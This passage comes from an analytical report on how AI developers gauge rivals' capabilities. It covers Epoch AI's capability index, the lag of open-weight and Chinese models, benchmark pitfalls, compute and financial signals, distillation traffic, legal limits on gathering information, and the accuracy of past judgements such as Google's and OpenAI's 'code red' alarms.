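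### The statistical model behind the ECI

Whichever method a developer uses, it ends up with a set of scores that it has to combine. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the approach that Epoch AI uses for the ECI. They assume that each AI model has a single ability, C, and that each benchmark has a difficulty, D, and a slope, α. The predicted score is

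score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

This is a logistic curve, which looks like a stretched S. A model whose ability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50 percent. The score approaches 100 percent as ability rises above the difficulty, and zero as it falls below. The slope determines how quickly the score changes with ability. If a benchmark mixes very easy and very hard tasks, scores climb gradually and the slope is low.

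On this scale, Ho and colleagues gave GPT-5 an ability of 2.65 and OpenAI's older o3 an ability of 2.51. These are the scores the formula predicts on three invented benchmarks, each with a slope of 3:

| Difficulty of the benchmark | GPT-5 | o3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 99.8% | 99.8% |
| 2.5 | 61% | 51% |
| 4.0 | 1.7% | 1.1% |

The models differ by ten percentage points on the middle benchmark and by less than one on the others. The easiest benchmark is saturated and both models fail nearly everything on the hardest, so neither is much use for comparing them.

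Nobody can observe abilities, difficulties or slopes directly, so Ho and colleagues estimated them all together from 1,324 scores, covering 179 models and 38 benchmarks. They used a computer to find the values that brought the predicted scores closest to the actual ones. Because the method relies on overlap between benchmarks, they left out any model with results on three or fewer benchmarks.

The formula uses only the difference between ability and difficulty, so adding the same number to every ability and difficulty changes nothing. The researchers therefore had to fix a zero point, and they chose the difficulty of WinoGrande, an easy benchmark. The published ECI uses a rescaled version. In one table, Epoch AI gives Claude 3.5 Sonnet exactly 130 and GPT-5 exactly 150, with no margins of error, so these two models presumably fix the scale. They are 0.84 apart in the paper, so one unit in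 the paper equals about 24 ECI points.

Ho and colleagues fitted a line relating ability to METR's time horizon, with an R² of 0.85 (1 is a perfect fit). On that line, five ECI points correspond to slightly more than a doubling of the time horizon, at least for models up to 2025.

The assumption of a single ability is obviously false, as the researchers acknowledge, but the errors it produces can show where a model is unusually strong or weak. Claude models did better than predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that uses images, while Google's Gemini models did the reverse. Ho and colleagues call this weak evidence that the two companies optimise for different things. A competitor could look for similar errors to find out where a rival has put its effort.

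### Turning points into months

If the leader has been gaining about 15 ECI points a year, a rival 5 points behind has the score the leader had about four months ago.

The rate is itself an estimate. The frontier trend in Ho and colleagues' paper is about 13 points a year. scaling01 fitted separate lines to individual companies and got 14.3 points a year for OpenAI and 25 for Anthropic (18.1 without Mythos Preview). At 25 points a year, the same 5 points equal only 2.4 months.

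Uncertainty in the scores matters even more. In the table with the two fixed models, Epoch AI scored Google's Gemini 3 Pro at 154.0, with an interval from 151.5 to 158.4. At 15 points a year, that interval spans about five and a half months of progress. In a later table, Epoch AI scored the same model at 153.5, with an interval from 150.8 to 161.4, or about eight and a half months. Gemini 3 Pro also went from two points ahead of GPT-5.2 in the first table to 0.3 points behind it in the second. A manager at Google or OpenAI checking which company had been ahead in December 2025 could therefore have got either answer, depending on when they looked.

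Two models' intervals can overlap even when one is quite clearly better, because some of the errors are shared. If the index overrates the difficulty of a benchmark that both models took, it will tend to overrate both models. Epoch AI allows for this with a technique called the bootstrap. It draws a random sample from all the benchmark scores, with some repeated and others left out, and recalculates the whole index. After many repetitions, it can count how often one model scores higher than the other.

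Epoch AI used this method to estimate how far open-weight models trail closed ones, which people can use only through the developer's own service. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, it took the best open-weight model and found the most recent date on which the best model of any kind was not significantly better, meaning that the open-weight model scored higher in at least 5 percent of the recalculations. The gap between the two dates averaged four months, or six months if the open-weight model had to have the higher score outright.

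The average difference over the same period was 8 points, or 6.4 months at 15 points a year. The stricter rule agrees with this simple conversion, and the headline figure of four months is closer to the shortest gap consistent with the data than to a best guess.

### How far behind are open-weight and Chinese models?

Estimates for open-weight models and for Chinese models are currently nearly interchangeable, because the strongest open-weight models are Chinese. The two groups don't fully overlap, since OpenAI and Google have also released open-weight models and Alibaba keeps some of its models closed.

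GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro have had the most outside attention. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports how both did on 70 short security tasks and on a simulated attack on a company network. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) uses the Artificial Analysis index to work out how far behind GLM-5.2 is.

| Model | Source and test | Comparable to | Months behind |
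|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | yaroslavvb, Artificial Analysis index | GPT-5.4 | 3.4 |
| GLM-5.2 | UK AISI, short cyber tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI, cyber | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI, overall | GPT-5.2 | 6 |
| GLM-5.2 | UK AISI, simulated network attack | Claude Opus 4.5 | just under 7 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | DeepSeek's own figures | Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 | 2 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | UK AISI, short cyber tasks | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 |
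| DeepSeek V4 Pro | CAISI, overall | GPT-5 | 8 |

The choice of tests explains much of this. CAISI committed to its nine benchmarks in advance, so it could not pick them by their results, and two of them were not public. V4 Pro nearly matched Claude Opus 4.6 on GPQA-Diamond (90 percent against 91) and beat it on three mathematics tests. On the two non-public tests, V4 Pro was far behind, with 44 percent against 60 on PortBench, a programming test, and 46 against 63 on the abstract puzzles of ARC-AGI-2.

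DeepSeek may have trained for the public tests, but the evidence is less clear than it looks. V4 Pro was also behind on the security puzzles, which are public, by 32 percent to 46. On GPQA-Diamond and the three mathematics tests, both models scored 90 percent or more, which left little room for a gap. High scores don't explain the result on FrontierScience, a public set of science problems on which V4 Pro scored 74 percent and Opus 4.6 scored 72. Some of the difference between two months and eight may come from how hard the tests were and whether the model had to act as an agent, rather than from whether the tests were public.

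The weighting of tests also affects the result. CAISI's statistical model resembles the ECI's, but it works with individual questions rather than whole benchmarks and gives every question the same slope. CAISI also gave equal weight to each of five fields. ARC-AGI-2 was the only abstract reasoning test among the nine, so it seems to have counted for about as much as the three mathematics tests together. CAISI's results for GLM-5.2 two months later don't include ARC-AGI-2, so the fall from eight months to six may be partly due to the change of tests.

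Epoch AI finds a shorter gap partly because of its 5 percent rule and partly because of its data. It can only score models with enough public benchmark results, and it warns that open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests. Its newer estimates of the gap in particular skills are longer. Summaries on its page *Open-weight models* put the best open-weight model six to seven months behind on cyber capability in October 2026, and open-weight models about seven months behind at working out from photographs how to assemble IKEA furniture.

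Longer tasks also produce longer gaps. The simulated network attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 as far as step 11, then stalled. UK AISI considers this weaker evidence than the results on short tasks, because it has only a few such simulations and cannot tell whether a model stalls because it lacks security skill or because it loses track of a long plan.

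The evidence on whether the gap is closing is mixed. UK AISI found that the gap in cyber capability narrowed from 6–10 months through most of 2025 to 4–7 months in 2026. Epoch AI's estimate of the gap in general capability rose slightly from the three months it gave in October 2025.

These gaps all look backward, so they are the same whether the leader has since improved a little or a lot. UK AISI found that GLM-5.2 matched models from before the large advances of April 2026, but says this result does not predict whether open-weight models will repeat those advances.

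In the joint test by UK AISI and CAISI, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of the network attack on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. The American models took full control of the target in 20 of 41 tasks on average, and Kimi K3 in none. But Kimi K3 completed the whole network attack in one of its ten attempts, which UK AISI and CAISI take as a sign that it can attack small, weakly defended systems on its own. For someone defending such a system, that ability is probably more important than how many months Kimi K3 is behind the American models.

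I would put the released Chinese models somewhere between four and eight months behind, depending on the skill.

 Amodei's range overlaps only with the upper half of that, though he may have been counting models that American companies had not yet released.

### What can go wrong with a score

The harness can change a score more than a new generation of models does. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation tested it on ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzles whose rules the model has to work out. Astra scored 62.7 percent in the foundation's standard harness, which it uses for every company's models. On the same day, Astra scored 99.9 percent in a harness that used OpenAI's features for managing what the model keeps in memory.

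A rival could reasonably use either figure. The lower one is better for comparing Astra with other models, and the foundation treats it as the like-for-like result. The higher one is a better guide to what OpenAI can get out of Astra. It would be a mistake to compare one company's model in a harness built for it with another company's model in a standard harness.

Smaller choices also affect scores. CAISI used a prompt that Z.ai recommends for mathematics questions, and GLM-5.2 scored 5 to 10 percent lower without it. CAISI also notes that its own scores on SWE-Bench Verified, a set of real programming problems, tend to be lower than other testers', probably because of differences in prompts, harnesses and how much text it lets a model process.

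Giving every model the same token limit may be unfair, because some models charge much more per token. UK AISI allowed each model up to 100 million tokens (the fragments of words that models read and write) for each attempt at the network attack. Using all of them costs about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro at list prices. An attacker with $85 could therefore give DeepSeek's model about 70 times as many tokens, or run it 70 times. A test with equal token limits compares the models' abilities, but is less useful for judging what someone could do with a fixed budget.

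Faulty questions make the best models look more alike than they are. If the answer key is wrong for 10 questions in 100, a perfect model will score about 90 percent. The ECI fits scores with a curve whose maximum is 100 percent, so it counts the points lost to faulty questions as a lack of ability.

Leaked questions push scores up instead. Suppose a model can solve half the questions on a benchmark, but a fifth of them were in its training data and it gets all of those right. It will score 60 percent instead of 50. If the model's other benchmarks leaked to the same extent, that adds about 3 ECI points on a benchmark with a slope of 3, or two and a half months of progress at 15 points a year.

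A company can also tune a model to a test without seeing the questions, by training it on similar tasks. Lambert (2026), in *Reading today's open-closed performance gap*, describes a market that makes this easier. Leading American companies pay very large sums for new training tasks, and the companies following them, often Chinese, buy the same material later at a steep discount. He thinks the Chinese developers focus slightly more on benchmarks because they want to look close behind the leaders, but he also considers their models strong. Such training does teach a model something, but the score overstates the model's general ability when the skill does not extend much beyond the test.

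The LessWrong post *How far behind are open models* compares how far open models lag on public and private benchmarks, and finds that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. It also notes that private testing can overstate the gap, because people who want to keep their questions private often run Chinese models through third-party hosting companies, which may serve the models badly.

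A developer that runs private tests on a rival's closed model has to send its questions to the rival's servers, and after that it can't be sure they are still private.

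## How can a developer estimate what a rival has not released?

All of these tests require access to the model. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic disclosed two models, Model 1 and Model 2, that outsiders could not access. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) describes both as successors to Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic's staff were already using Model 2 heavily for tasks such as writing software and generating training data. The company called it a "noticeable improvement" on Mythos 5 for many internal tasks, though a smaller step than Mythos Preview had been.

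Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic had no plans to release Model 2, and described it as one of many exploratory versions that the company trains without intending to release. A rival might mistake such a model for the next product, a few weeks early. thezvi suggests that Model 2 might be specialised for internal work, too dangerous to release, or likely to help competitors. A rival would want to respond quite differently in each case.

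In the disclosure, Model 2 scored 62.8 percent on a test of how well models could substitute for Anthropic's own researchers, while Mythos Preview scored 54.8 and Mythos 5 scored 50.3. Since Mythos 5 is newer than Mythos Preview and scored lower, the test is at best a rough guide to general capability. The report also described the situation on 15 July, a month before it came out. Outsiders are unlikely to measure Model 2 better than Anthropic, which said it was less confident in its assessment than before because its most concrete tests no longer picked up improvements.

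In November, sources told Mills that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies could safely release their most powerful internal models. Some insiders thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted to stop training new models. This is decent evidence that the internal models are well ahead of the public ones, but it doesn't show how far. A company can find a model unsafe to release because the model is very capable or because the company's controls are weak.

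Results produced with an internal model can be more informative. Mills reports that an Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open for more than 150 years. An unreleased OpenAI model helped solve hundreds of mathematical problems. A competitor that checks such a proof learns something the model can do, at least with expert help. The competitor doesn't learn how much help the model had, how often it failed, or whether it is equally strong at anything else.

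### Chips, power and OpenAI's estimate of Anthropic

Computing capacity is the most popular indirect sign, partly because large data centres are hard to hide. Satellite images can show the buildings, cooling equipment and electrical substations, and planning and air-quality permits may list how many generators a site will have. An observer can combine this information with reported chip purchases to estimate how much computing a site will support, often well before it is finished. These estimates are therefore more useful for judging what a rival could train next year than what it has already trained.

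Satellite images of a data centre don't show whose models run inside. Colossus 1, a data centre in Memphis, belongs to SpaceXAI, which develops its own models. Augment's *Anthropic's S-1* reports that SpaceX's share prospectus disclosed a contract giving Anthropic exclusive use of the site, with more than 220,000 Nvidia chips and 300 megawatts of power, for $1.25 billion a month. An observer relying on satellite images would have attributed that computing capacity to SpaceXAI.

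Suppliers' financial accounts can correct such mistakes, but not reliably. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* points out that Anthropic's two largest supply deals, with Google and Amazon, appear in those companies' filings only as part of larger totals. The smaller deals are easier to find.

OpenAI made an estimate of this kind in an April 2026 memo to investors headed "Compute is the ballgame". *OpenAI Highlights Massive Compute Advantage Over Anthropic to Investors*, by taekim, gives most of the figures. OpenAI's own figure for 2027 comes from *OpenAI tells investors it has computing advantage over Anthropic*, by Ghaffary, who saw the memo for Bloomberg.

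| | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, own figures | 1.9 gigawatts | not reported | "low-double-digit" gigawatts |
| Anthropic, as estimated by OpenAI | 1.4 gigawatts | 3–4 gigawatts | 7–8 gigawatts |

Neither account explains how OpenAI arrived at 1.4 gigawatts. When Bloomberg asked Anthropic about the memo, the company pointed to an earlier statement by its finance chief, Krishna Rao, who had called a new deal with Google and Broadcom "our most significant compute commitment to date". The statement neither confirmed nor disputed OpenAI's estimate.

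OpenAI told investors that its lead was "widening". Its lead over Anthropic was widening in gigawatts, from 0.5 in 2025 to at least 2 in 2027, but the ratio of their capacities could move either way. It would fall from 1.36 in 2025 to 1.25 if OpenAI reached 10 gigawatts and Anthropic 8, and rise to 1.7 if they reached 12 and 7. The ratio probably matters more for capability, since an extra gigawatt makes less difference to a company that already has ten than to one that has two. OpenAI also wanted the investors' money, so the memo may not reflect what its own planners believed.

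The memo cited the analyst Ben Thompson's suggestion that Anthropic may have limited the release of Mythos partly because it was short of computing capacity. Amodei has described the delay as a costly safety decision. Both could be true, and outsiders may find it hard to tell caution from a shortage of chips.

### What spending and revenue add

Anthropic's prospectus, published in October 2026, does not settle the matter. It gives no computing capacity in gigawatts and no breakdown by type of chip, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*.

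We can't use Anthropic's spending to check OpenAI's figure of 1.4 gigawatts for Anthropic's capacity at the end of 2025, because prices per gigawatt may differ by a factor of five. Anthropic spent $7.33 billion on computing in 2025, according to The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks*. If its capacity averaged 0.7 gigawatts over the year, half of OpenAI's year-end figure, it paid about $10 billion per gigawatt per year. The SpaceX contract costs $15 billion a year, which is $50 billion per gigawatt if it covers only the 300 megawatts at Colossus 1. Cape Fear Advisors describes the contract as covering two clusters, which would make the price lower.

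A check based on shares of the world's AI computing isn't much more precise. A researcher at Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI used 10 to 15 percent of the world's operational AI computing at the end of 2025. If that share corresponds to OpenAI's 1.9 gigawatts, the world had 13 to 19 gigawatts, and Anthropic's 1.4 gigawatts would be 7 to 11 percent of it. The same researcher thought that the five best-resourced developers together probably used less than half, so OpenAI's estimate could be too high or too low.

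The accounts are more helpful on how Anthropic uses its computing. In the first half of 2026 it spent $8.95 billion on computing, and Tom's Hardware estimates that at least $5.93 billion of this went on training, research and internal use. A rival that assumed most of the chips were serving customers would have badly underestimated the computing available for research. But the $5.93 billion covers small experiments and employees' everyday use of Claude as well as large training runs, and Anthropic doesn't disclose how much goes to each.

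Revenue mainly shows how much customers want the models a company has already released, and how much the company can afford to spend on the next ones. Companies can also count it in different ways. In April 2026 Anthropic announced annualised revenue of more than $30 billion. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Exec Reveals New Strategy in Leaked Memo* reports that OpenAI's chief revenue officer, Denise Dresser, told staff that Anthropic's accounting made revenue "look bigger than it is". She attributed an excess of roughly $8 billion to the way Anthropic counted revenue that it shares with Amazon and Google. A competitor would need to work out whether the headline figure was overstated before using it to predict how many chips Anthropic could buy.

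### From chips to a training run

Suppose a developer has good reason to think that a rival used 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips for 90 days. An H100 can perform about 10^15 operations a second at the numerical precision that developers commonly use for training. In practice, chips spend much of their time waiting for data or for one another, so assume that they achieve 35 percent of that. Ninety days is 7.776 million seconds. The total is therefore

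100,000 × 10^15 × 0.35 × 7,776,000 ≈ 2.7 × 10^26 operations

For comparison, Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* cites an analysis of leaked data suggesting that OpenAI trained GPT-4 on about 25,000 A100 chips for 90 to 100 days. An A100 is roughly a third as fast as an H100. If the A100s also ran at 35 percent of their peak speed, GPT-4's training took about 2.4 × 10^25 operations, so the hypothetical run is about eleven times larger.

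It would still use only a small part of a large developer's capacity. At Colossus 1, 300 megawatts supports about 220,000 chips, or roughly 1.4 kilowatts each with cooling and other equipment included. On that basis 100,000 chips need about 136 megawatts, a tenth of what OpenAI thought Anthropic had. If Anthropic had instead devoted half its capacity to one run, the total would have been about 1.4 × 10^27 operations. (This treats all of Anthropic's chips as similar to those at Colossus 1, although it also uses Google's and Amazon's own designs.)

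So even a precise count of chips leaves a fivefold uncertainty, because the true figure depends on a decision inside the company. Transformer describes how easily an outsider can guess that decision wrong. Each new GPT generation had used roughly 100 times as much computing as the last. If GPT-5 had followed that pattern, it would have needed about 10^27 operations for pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict large amounts of text. But Epoch AI estimated that GPT-5 used less computing than GPT-4.5, which was released only months earlier. OpenAI had found ways to improve a model with less computing, and Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, estimated that a run of 10^27 operations would have tied up around half of OpenAI's chips for three months.

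### From a training run to capability

The next step, estimating capability from 2.7 × 10^26 operations, is much less certain because an observer has to guess how good the rival's training methods are. Developers keep finding better methods, so the same number of operations produces a better model each year.

Published estimates of the rate of improvement differ widely. Anson Ho, Tamay Besiroglu and others estimated in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024) that the computing needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months, with a 95 percent interval of roughly 5 to 14 months. Amodei guessed in early 2025 that the improvement was about fourfold a year, which would halve the computing needed every six months. Ho and colleagues used the method behind the ECI and got higher rates than earlier research, though they consider their results broadly consistent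 with that research.

Suppose the observer last had a clear view of the rival's methods two years ago. This is what the run would be worth in operations of that older kind:

| Time for the computing needed to halve | Improvement over two years | The run, in operations of two years ago |
|---|---|---|
| 14 months | 3.3-fold | 8.9 × 10^26 |
| 8 months | 8-fold | 2.2 × 10^27 |
| 5 months | 28-fold | 7.6 × 10^27 |

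The top and bottom rows differ by a factor of 8.5, far more than the error from miscounting the chips by a factor of two. The uncertainty about one company is probably larger still, because these rates are averages over many developers and an observer wants to know about a rival's best secret methods.

A comparison between the United States and China gives a rough way to convert that factor into months. 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice and publishes on AI risk, reports that the United States has about 16 times as much AI computing as China. Researchers would expect Chinese models to be 13 months behind based on computing alone. Sixteen is four times four, so each fourfold difference corresponds to about six and a half months. At that rate, the 8.5-fold uncertainty about methods amounts to ten months, longer than the whole gap between American and Chinese models in most of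 the tests described earlier. The difference between OpenAI's 1.9 gigawatts and Anthropic's 1.4 would amount to about six weeks.

The exchange rate is crude and may not hold between two American companies. But it suggests that estimates of computing power can show which companies could compete at the frontier, though not which of two similar companies is ahead.

A simpler method is to extend the trend in the rival's released models to the present. If those models' scores have been rising by 15 ECI points a year and the rival's internal model is three months ahead of its public one, the internal model should score about four points higher. This works as a starting point if the rival keeps its old pace, but METR found Anthropic's faster progress only by including models that the public could not use.

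### People, papers and leaks

Job adverts show what a company wants to do. If a rival starts recruiting chip designers or specialists in biological weapons, it is probably planning something in those areas or worried about them. But adverts are slow to appear and easy to misread. Departures are harder to interpret, since people may leave because they are alarmed or bored, because they have become rich, or because another employer pays more.

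Former employees sometimes describe the general direction of research. In 2025, when many people thought pretraining had stopped producing gains, OpenAI's former chief research officer, Bob McGrew, posted that it "isn't dead". OpenAI has since published figures on its own models that support him. His remark would have helped a rival decide whether to keep investing in pretraining, but he did not say when OpenAI would make its next advance or how large it would be.

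Those figures appeared in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, an OpenAI essay by the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. He published the log-perplexities of OpenAI's models from GPT-3.5 onwards, figures that developers usually treat as trade secrets. To measure log-perplexity, a developer gives a model text it has not trained on and records the probability the model assigned to each actual next token. Log-perplexity is the average of the negative logarithms of those probabilities, so lower is better. With natural logarithms, GPT-3.5's score of 0.99 means it typically gave the right token a probability of about 37 percent. At 0.76, the level at which OpenAI's models began to produce major results in mathematics, the probability is about 47 percent.

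Pachocki acknowledged that publishing the numbers, which include unreleased work, "gives competitors a clearer picture of where we stand". thezvi writes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that the graph shows a large improvement from GPT-5.2 to GPT-6.2 and a further one to the next internal model. Competitors also learned that OpenAI expects new capabilities at around 0.68 to 0.70.

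They can't easily place themselves on the same graph, though. OpenAI measured its models on its own private code, which no rival can use. Companies also divide text into tokens differently, which alone changes the score. The measure also leaves out the gains from training a model to reason at length before it answers. thezvi notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar scores although they are almost three years apart. A rival relying on perplexity alone would have thought that OpenAI made almost no progress in that time.

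### A rival's traffic on one's own service

80,000 Hours reports that Chinese models are about six and a half months behind American ones, rather than the 13 months that China's chip count would suggest. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, estimates that distillation closes roughly half the gap, as much as having four times as many chips would. That would account for the whole difference between 13 months and six and a half. But the 13-month figure depends on an accurate chip count. If the count omitted chips that Chinese companies rent abroad or smuggle in, the predicted lag would be shorter, leaving a smaller difference for distillation to explain.

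Distillation also gives the company being copied information about its rival that satellite images can't. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude.

| Developer | Exchanges | What the prompts targeted | Evidence Anthropic gave |
|---|---|---|---|
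| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading answers, censorship-safe replies to political questions | Synchronised traffic and shared payment methods; request metadata traced to specific researchers |
| Moonshot AI | over 3.4 million | Reasoning with tools, coding, computer use, vision | Request metadata that matched senior employees' public profiles |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | Coding and the use of tools | Request metadata and infrastructure; timing that matched its public product plans |

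Because a single prompt seldom reveals much, Anthropic looked for tens of thousands of variations on one request, sent from hundreds of coordinated accounts and aimed at the same narrow skill. It also compared internet addresses, and in some cases other companies had seen the same people on their own services. Anthropic expressed high confidence in all three attributions, but outsiders cannot verify them because it did not publish the underlying records.

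The MiniMax case is the most useful for judging an unreleased model. Anthropic noticed the traffic before MiniMax had launched the model it was training, so Anthropic could see which skills MiniMax wanted the model to have and roughly when MiniMax was working on them. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

That June, Anthropic made a larger accusation in a letter to senators and White House officials. Eastland reports in *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of 'illicitly' accessing Claude AI model* that, according to the letter, operators linked to Alibaba had collected 28.8 million exchanges between April and June. Alibaba had no comment.

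None of these counts shows how good the resulting model will be. Anthropic claims that the Chinese developers' advances depend "in significant part" on capabilities taken from American models, but testing that would require comparing models trained with and without the copied answers. DeepSeek's share of the February total was under 1 percent. Anthropic also supports strict export controls, and it used the accusations to argue that rapid Chinese progress doesn't mean the controls have failed. That argument may be right, but Anthropic had a reason to conclude that distillation contributed a lot.

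This source also gives the leader information about followers but gives followers little about the leader, because a developer sees it only when a rival tries to copy its model. It is still relevant to the forward-looking gap. If followers depend heavily on copying, they should slow down when the leader keeps its best model internal, and a forecast based on their past speed will overstate the threat they pose.

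### Legal limits on learning about rivals

Most of the methods above are lawful. In the United States, the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 lets the owner of a trade secret sue someone who acquires it by "improper means", which include theft, bribery, misrepresentation and persuading somebody to break a duty of secrecy. This rules out paying a rival's engineer for the training code. The Act doesn't count reverse engineering or independent discovery as improper, so a developer can photograph a data centre from a public place, read a prospectus or work out from a model's answers how its maker probably trained it, as long as it hasn't agreed to terms that forbid this.

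Confidentiality agreements cover much of the most useful information. A company can hire a rival's researcher for their general skill, but if it encourages them to reveal unpublished results, both may be liable. Similar restrictions apply to suppliers. Google sells Anthropic computing capacity worth at least $114.5 billion while competing with it through Gemini, and SpaceXAI, also a competitor, sells it capacity at Colossus 1. The staff who run those data centres must know far more about Anthropic's capacity than OpenAI's analysts do, but contracts normally forbid suppliers to share such information with colleagues who compete with the customer.

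Competition law makes it risky for rivals to tell each other what they have. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. If companies privately exchange their release dates, prices or plans for new capacity, a court may infer such an agreement, and in some cases the exchange itself can be unlawful. Sharing evidence of an attack or a dangerous failure is easier to defend, because it needn't reveal anything about future products.

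Anthropic, OpenAI and Google already share information about distillation. But Anthropic believes antitrust rules make such sharing harder for American developers, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Anthropic, fighting lawsuits over alleged copying of song lyrics, accuses Alibaba*, and has asked Congress to make it easier.

Pachocki's proposal would go much further. He wants developers to agree on a level of perplexity, combined with other measurements, that none of them will pass until they can monitor their models better. To keep to such a limit, each company would need to know roughly where the others stood. A court might treat the pact as an agreement among competitors to hold back their products, whatever its purpose, so the companies would probably want explicit government permission first.

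## How accurate have developers' judgements of their rivals been?

Developers rarely publish their judgements of one another, but some have become public through leaked memos, interviews and investor documents. Several are now old enough to check against what the rivals went on to do.

### Google and OpenAI

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and it gained a million users in five days. Three weeks after the launch, the New York Times reported that Google's management had declared a "code red", fearing that people would take their questions to a chatbot instead of a search engine.

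The alarm was more about the product than the technology. Google had a comparable language model, LaMDA, which it had largely kept from the public. CNBC reported that employees at a company meeting that December asked whether Google had missed an opportunity. Jeff Dean, who led its AI research, answered that Google had similar capabilities but had to move more cautiously than a small start-up because it had more reputation to lose.

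Dean may have been right about the model behind ChatGPT, a version of GPT-3.5, but OpenAI had a better one that was still unreleased. It had finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, as it disclosed when it launched that model the following March. Google released Gemini Ultra, its first model with a serious claim to match GPT-4, in February 2024, eleven months after GPT-4's launch. So Google probably underrated OpenAI's technology even during its code red.

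Google may have overrated the threat its rivals posed to search. Its search revenue rose from about $162 billion in 2022 to $198 billion in 2024. This growth doesn't prove that Google was wrong to be alarmed, because the company responded by merging its two main AI laboratories and adding AI answers to search, and nobody knows what would have happened otherwise.

Google launched Gemini 3 on 18 November 2025, and it scored higher than OpenAI's models on many public benchmarks. About two weeks later OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, declared a code red in a memo to staff, which The Information and the Wall Street Journal reported. He postponed work on advertising and on shopping and health assistants so that employees could concentrate on improving ChatGPT.

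Altman seems to have been right that Google had caught up. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on 11 December, and Epoch AI's tables differ on whether it or Gemini 3 Pro was ahead. But by his own account, he had overestimated the immediate damage to OpenAI. On the day of the release, he told CNBC that Gemini 3 had affected OpenAI's metrics less than the company had feared.

He also said that month that OpenAI would probably declare an alarm like this once or twice a year. That policy could make sense even if most of the alarms are false, because missing a real threat could do far more harm than needlessly delaying a few products. But it makes a code red poor evidence of what a company's leaders think is most likely.

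Jerry Tworek, a vice president of research at OpenAI until January 2026, blamed the company for losing its lead. The Indian Express' *Former OpenAI research head says Google caught up after ChatGPT momentum faded* reports that he thought a company with OpenAI's advantages should always stay ahead. He said that Google began to take language models seriously after ChatGPT appeared, and that OpenAI's fumbling allowed Google to get "very, very close". He didn't name the biggest mistake, but he said companies had become less willing to take risks in research because they needed more users and had to pay for computing while competing to have the best model.

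Altman thought Google began to take OpenAI seriously later than that. He said in December 2025 that Google could have crushed OpenAI if it had done so in 2023. The two accounts conflict on timing, and both men had a personal stake in how people explained the lost lead. Either way, anyone who judged Google by its first chatbot, Bard, in 2023 would have badly underestimated where it would be two years later. People could not tell much from Bard's answers about how much computing power and research talent Google could redirect once its managers decided to.

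### DeepSeek in January 2025

In May 2024 Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, told Bloomberg that the United States was probably two or three years ahead of China in AI. But by December he was telling ABC that China had caught up remarkably in the previous six months. Some people at American developers had noticed DeepSeek earlier. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote in his newsletter in 2024 that Chinese AI models would become as familiar as Chinese electric cars and drones.

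DeepSeek released its V3 model on 26 December 2024 and R1, a version trained to reason at length before answering, on 20 January 2025. The investor Marc Andreessen called it AI's Sputnik moment, and Nvidia lost almost $600 billion of its market value in one day, as 80,000 Hours recounts. Many people concluded that China had caught up.

Much of the shock came from DeepSeek's claim to have trained its model for about $6 million. DeepSeek had multiplied 2.788 million hours of chip time by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour, which gives $5.6 million. This covered only the final training of V3. DeepSeek said in its technical report that the figure left out earlier research and experiments, but many people compared it with American companies' whole budgets.

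Altman called DeepSeek's R1 impressive for its price and said OpenAI would bring some releases forward. Nine days after R1's launch, Amodei estimated in an essay that DeepSeek had come close to matching American models seven to ten months older. He thought it had done so for a good deal less money, but that the savings were far smaller than people were claiming.

Amodei's estimate has held up well. Epoch AI later calculated that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to fourteen months. Schmidt's estimate of two or three years was much too long, and the people who said in January 2025 that China had caught up were also wrong. Opinions about the gap shifted by years within a few months, far more than the gap Epoch AI measured. 80,000 Hours still puts it at about six months.

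Amodei was also arguing for strict export controls on chips, and that case was easier to make if DeepSeek was good but not ahead. His judgement could still be accurate even if it served his company's interests.

### Do Americans now overrate China?

Zilan Qian, who researches Chinese AI at GovAI, argued in December 2026 that American opinion never recovered from the DeepSeek shock. Chinese models have consistently trailed on benchmarks, yet people still say that China is catching up or even winning. In Washington she heard several people say that the United States needed a larger lead before it could comfortably slow down, but nobody had a clear answer when she asked how large.

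She thinks people support their fears with facts that have little to do with how capable frontier models are. Some of these facts are about what goes into AI, such as talent, electricity and data. Others are about what happens after a company has built a model, such as how many people use it. She also thinks commentators exaggerate these facts by treating a government's ambition as an achievement or a resource as a capability.

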